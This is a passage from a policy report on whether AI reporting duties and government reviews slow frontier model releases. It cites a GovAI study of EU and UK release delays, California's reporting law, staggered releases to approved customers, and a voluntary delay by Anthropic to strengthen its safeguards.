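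Either kind of protection works only if companies know what it covers. Many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies that fear a penalty for silence may report everything, which would overwhelm officials with trivial results. Others may report too little because they worry that the legal protection does not cover a particular disclosure.

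### Delays under laws already in force

The best measurements concern when companies release models, not how fast they develop them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Using public sources, the paper tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law.

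In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) overstates the finding by blaming those rules for the full 11 percent. Nine of the 68 cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law also limits how companies can use personal data, including to train models, which is a much bigger obstacle than a duty to answer questions. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act, which does require reports, had delayed any release. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period GovAI studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

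A late release in one market does not necessarily mean slower development. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. But Anthropic had already finished the model and gave European software developers access on the same day as American ones.

The difference between the EU and the United Kingdom is more relevant to reporting. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, but GovAI thinks the EU probably had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A reporting duty with unclear terms could make companies hesitate in the same way, even if the form were short. Delays generally became less common over time, perhaps partly because regulators had clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay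 or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

There is less evidence about the American reporting laws. Only California's is in force, and no developer appears to have published what it spends on compliance. OpenAI released several frontier models while California's law was in force, and in August it asked the state to strengthen that law. It probably wouldn't have done so if the reports took up weeks of its researchers' time. But a large company may support rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet, so OpenAI's request doesn't show that the burden is low for everyone.

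The effects of government reviews are easier to see than those of reporting. When OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6, only about 20 government-approved customers could use it at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

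Companies also delay models by choice. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed the model to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is longer than the 30 days that the June 2026 order allows for a government review.

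Companies voluntarily delay releases for so long that researchers could not detect a few days lost to paperwork by comparing release dates. They would need companies to record how many hours each filing took and which staff did the work. BIS could ask for those figures at the end of its next survey of AI developers and compare them with its own estimate.
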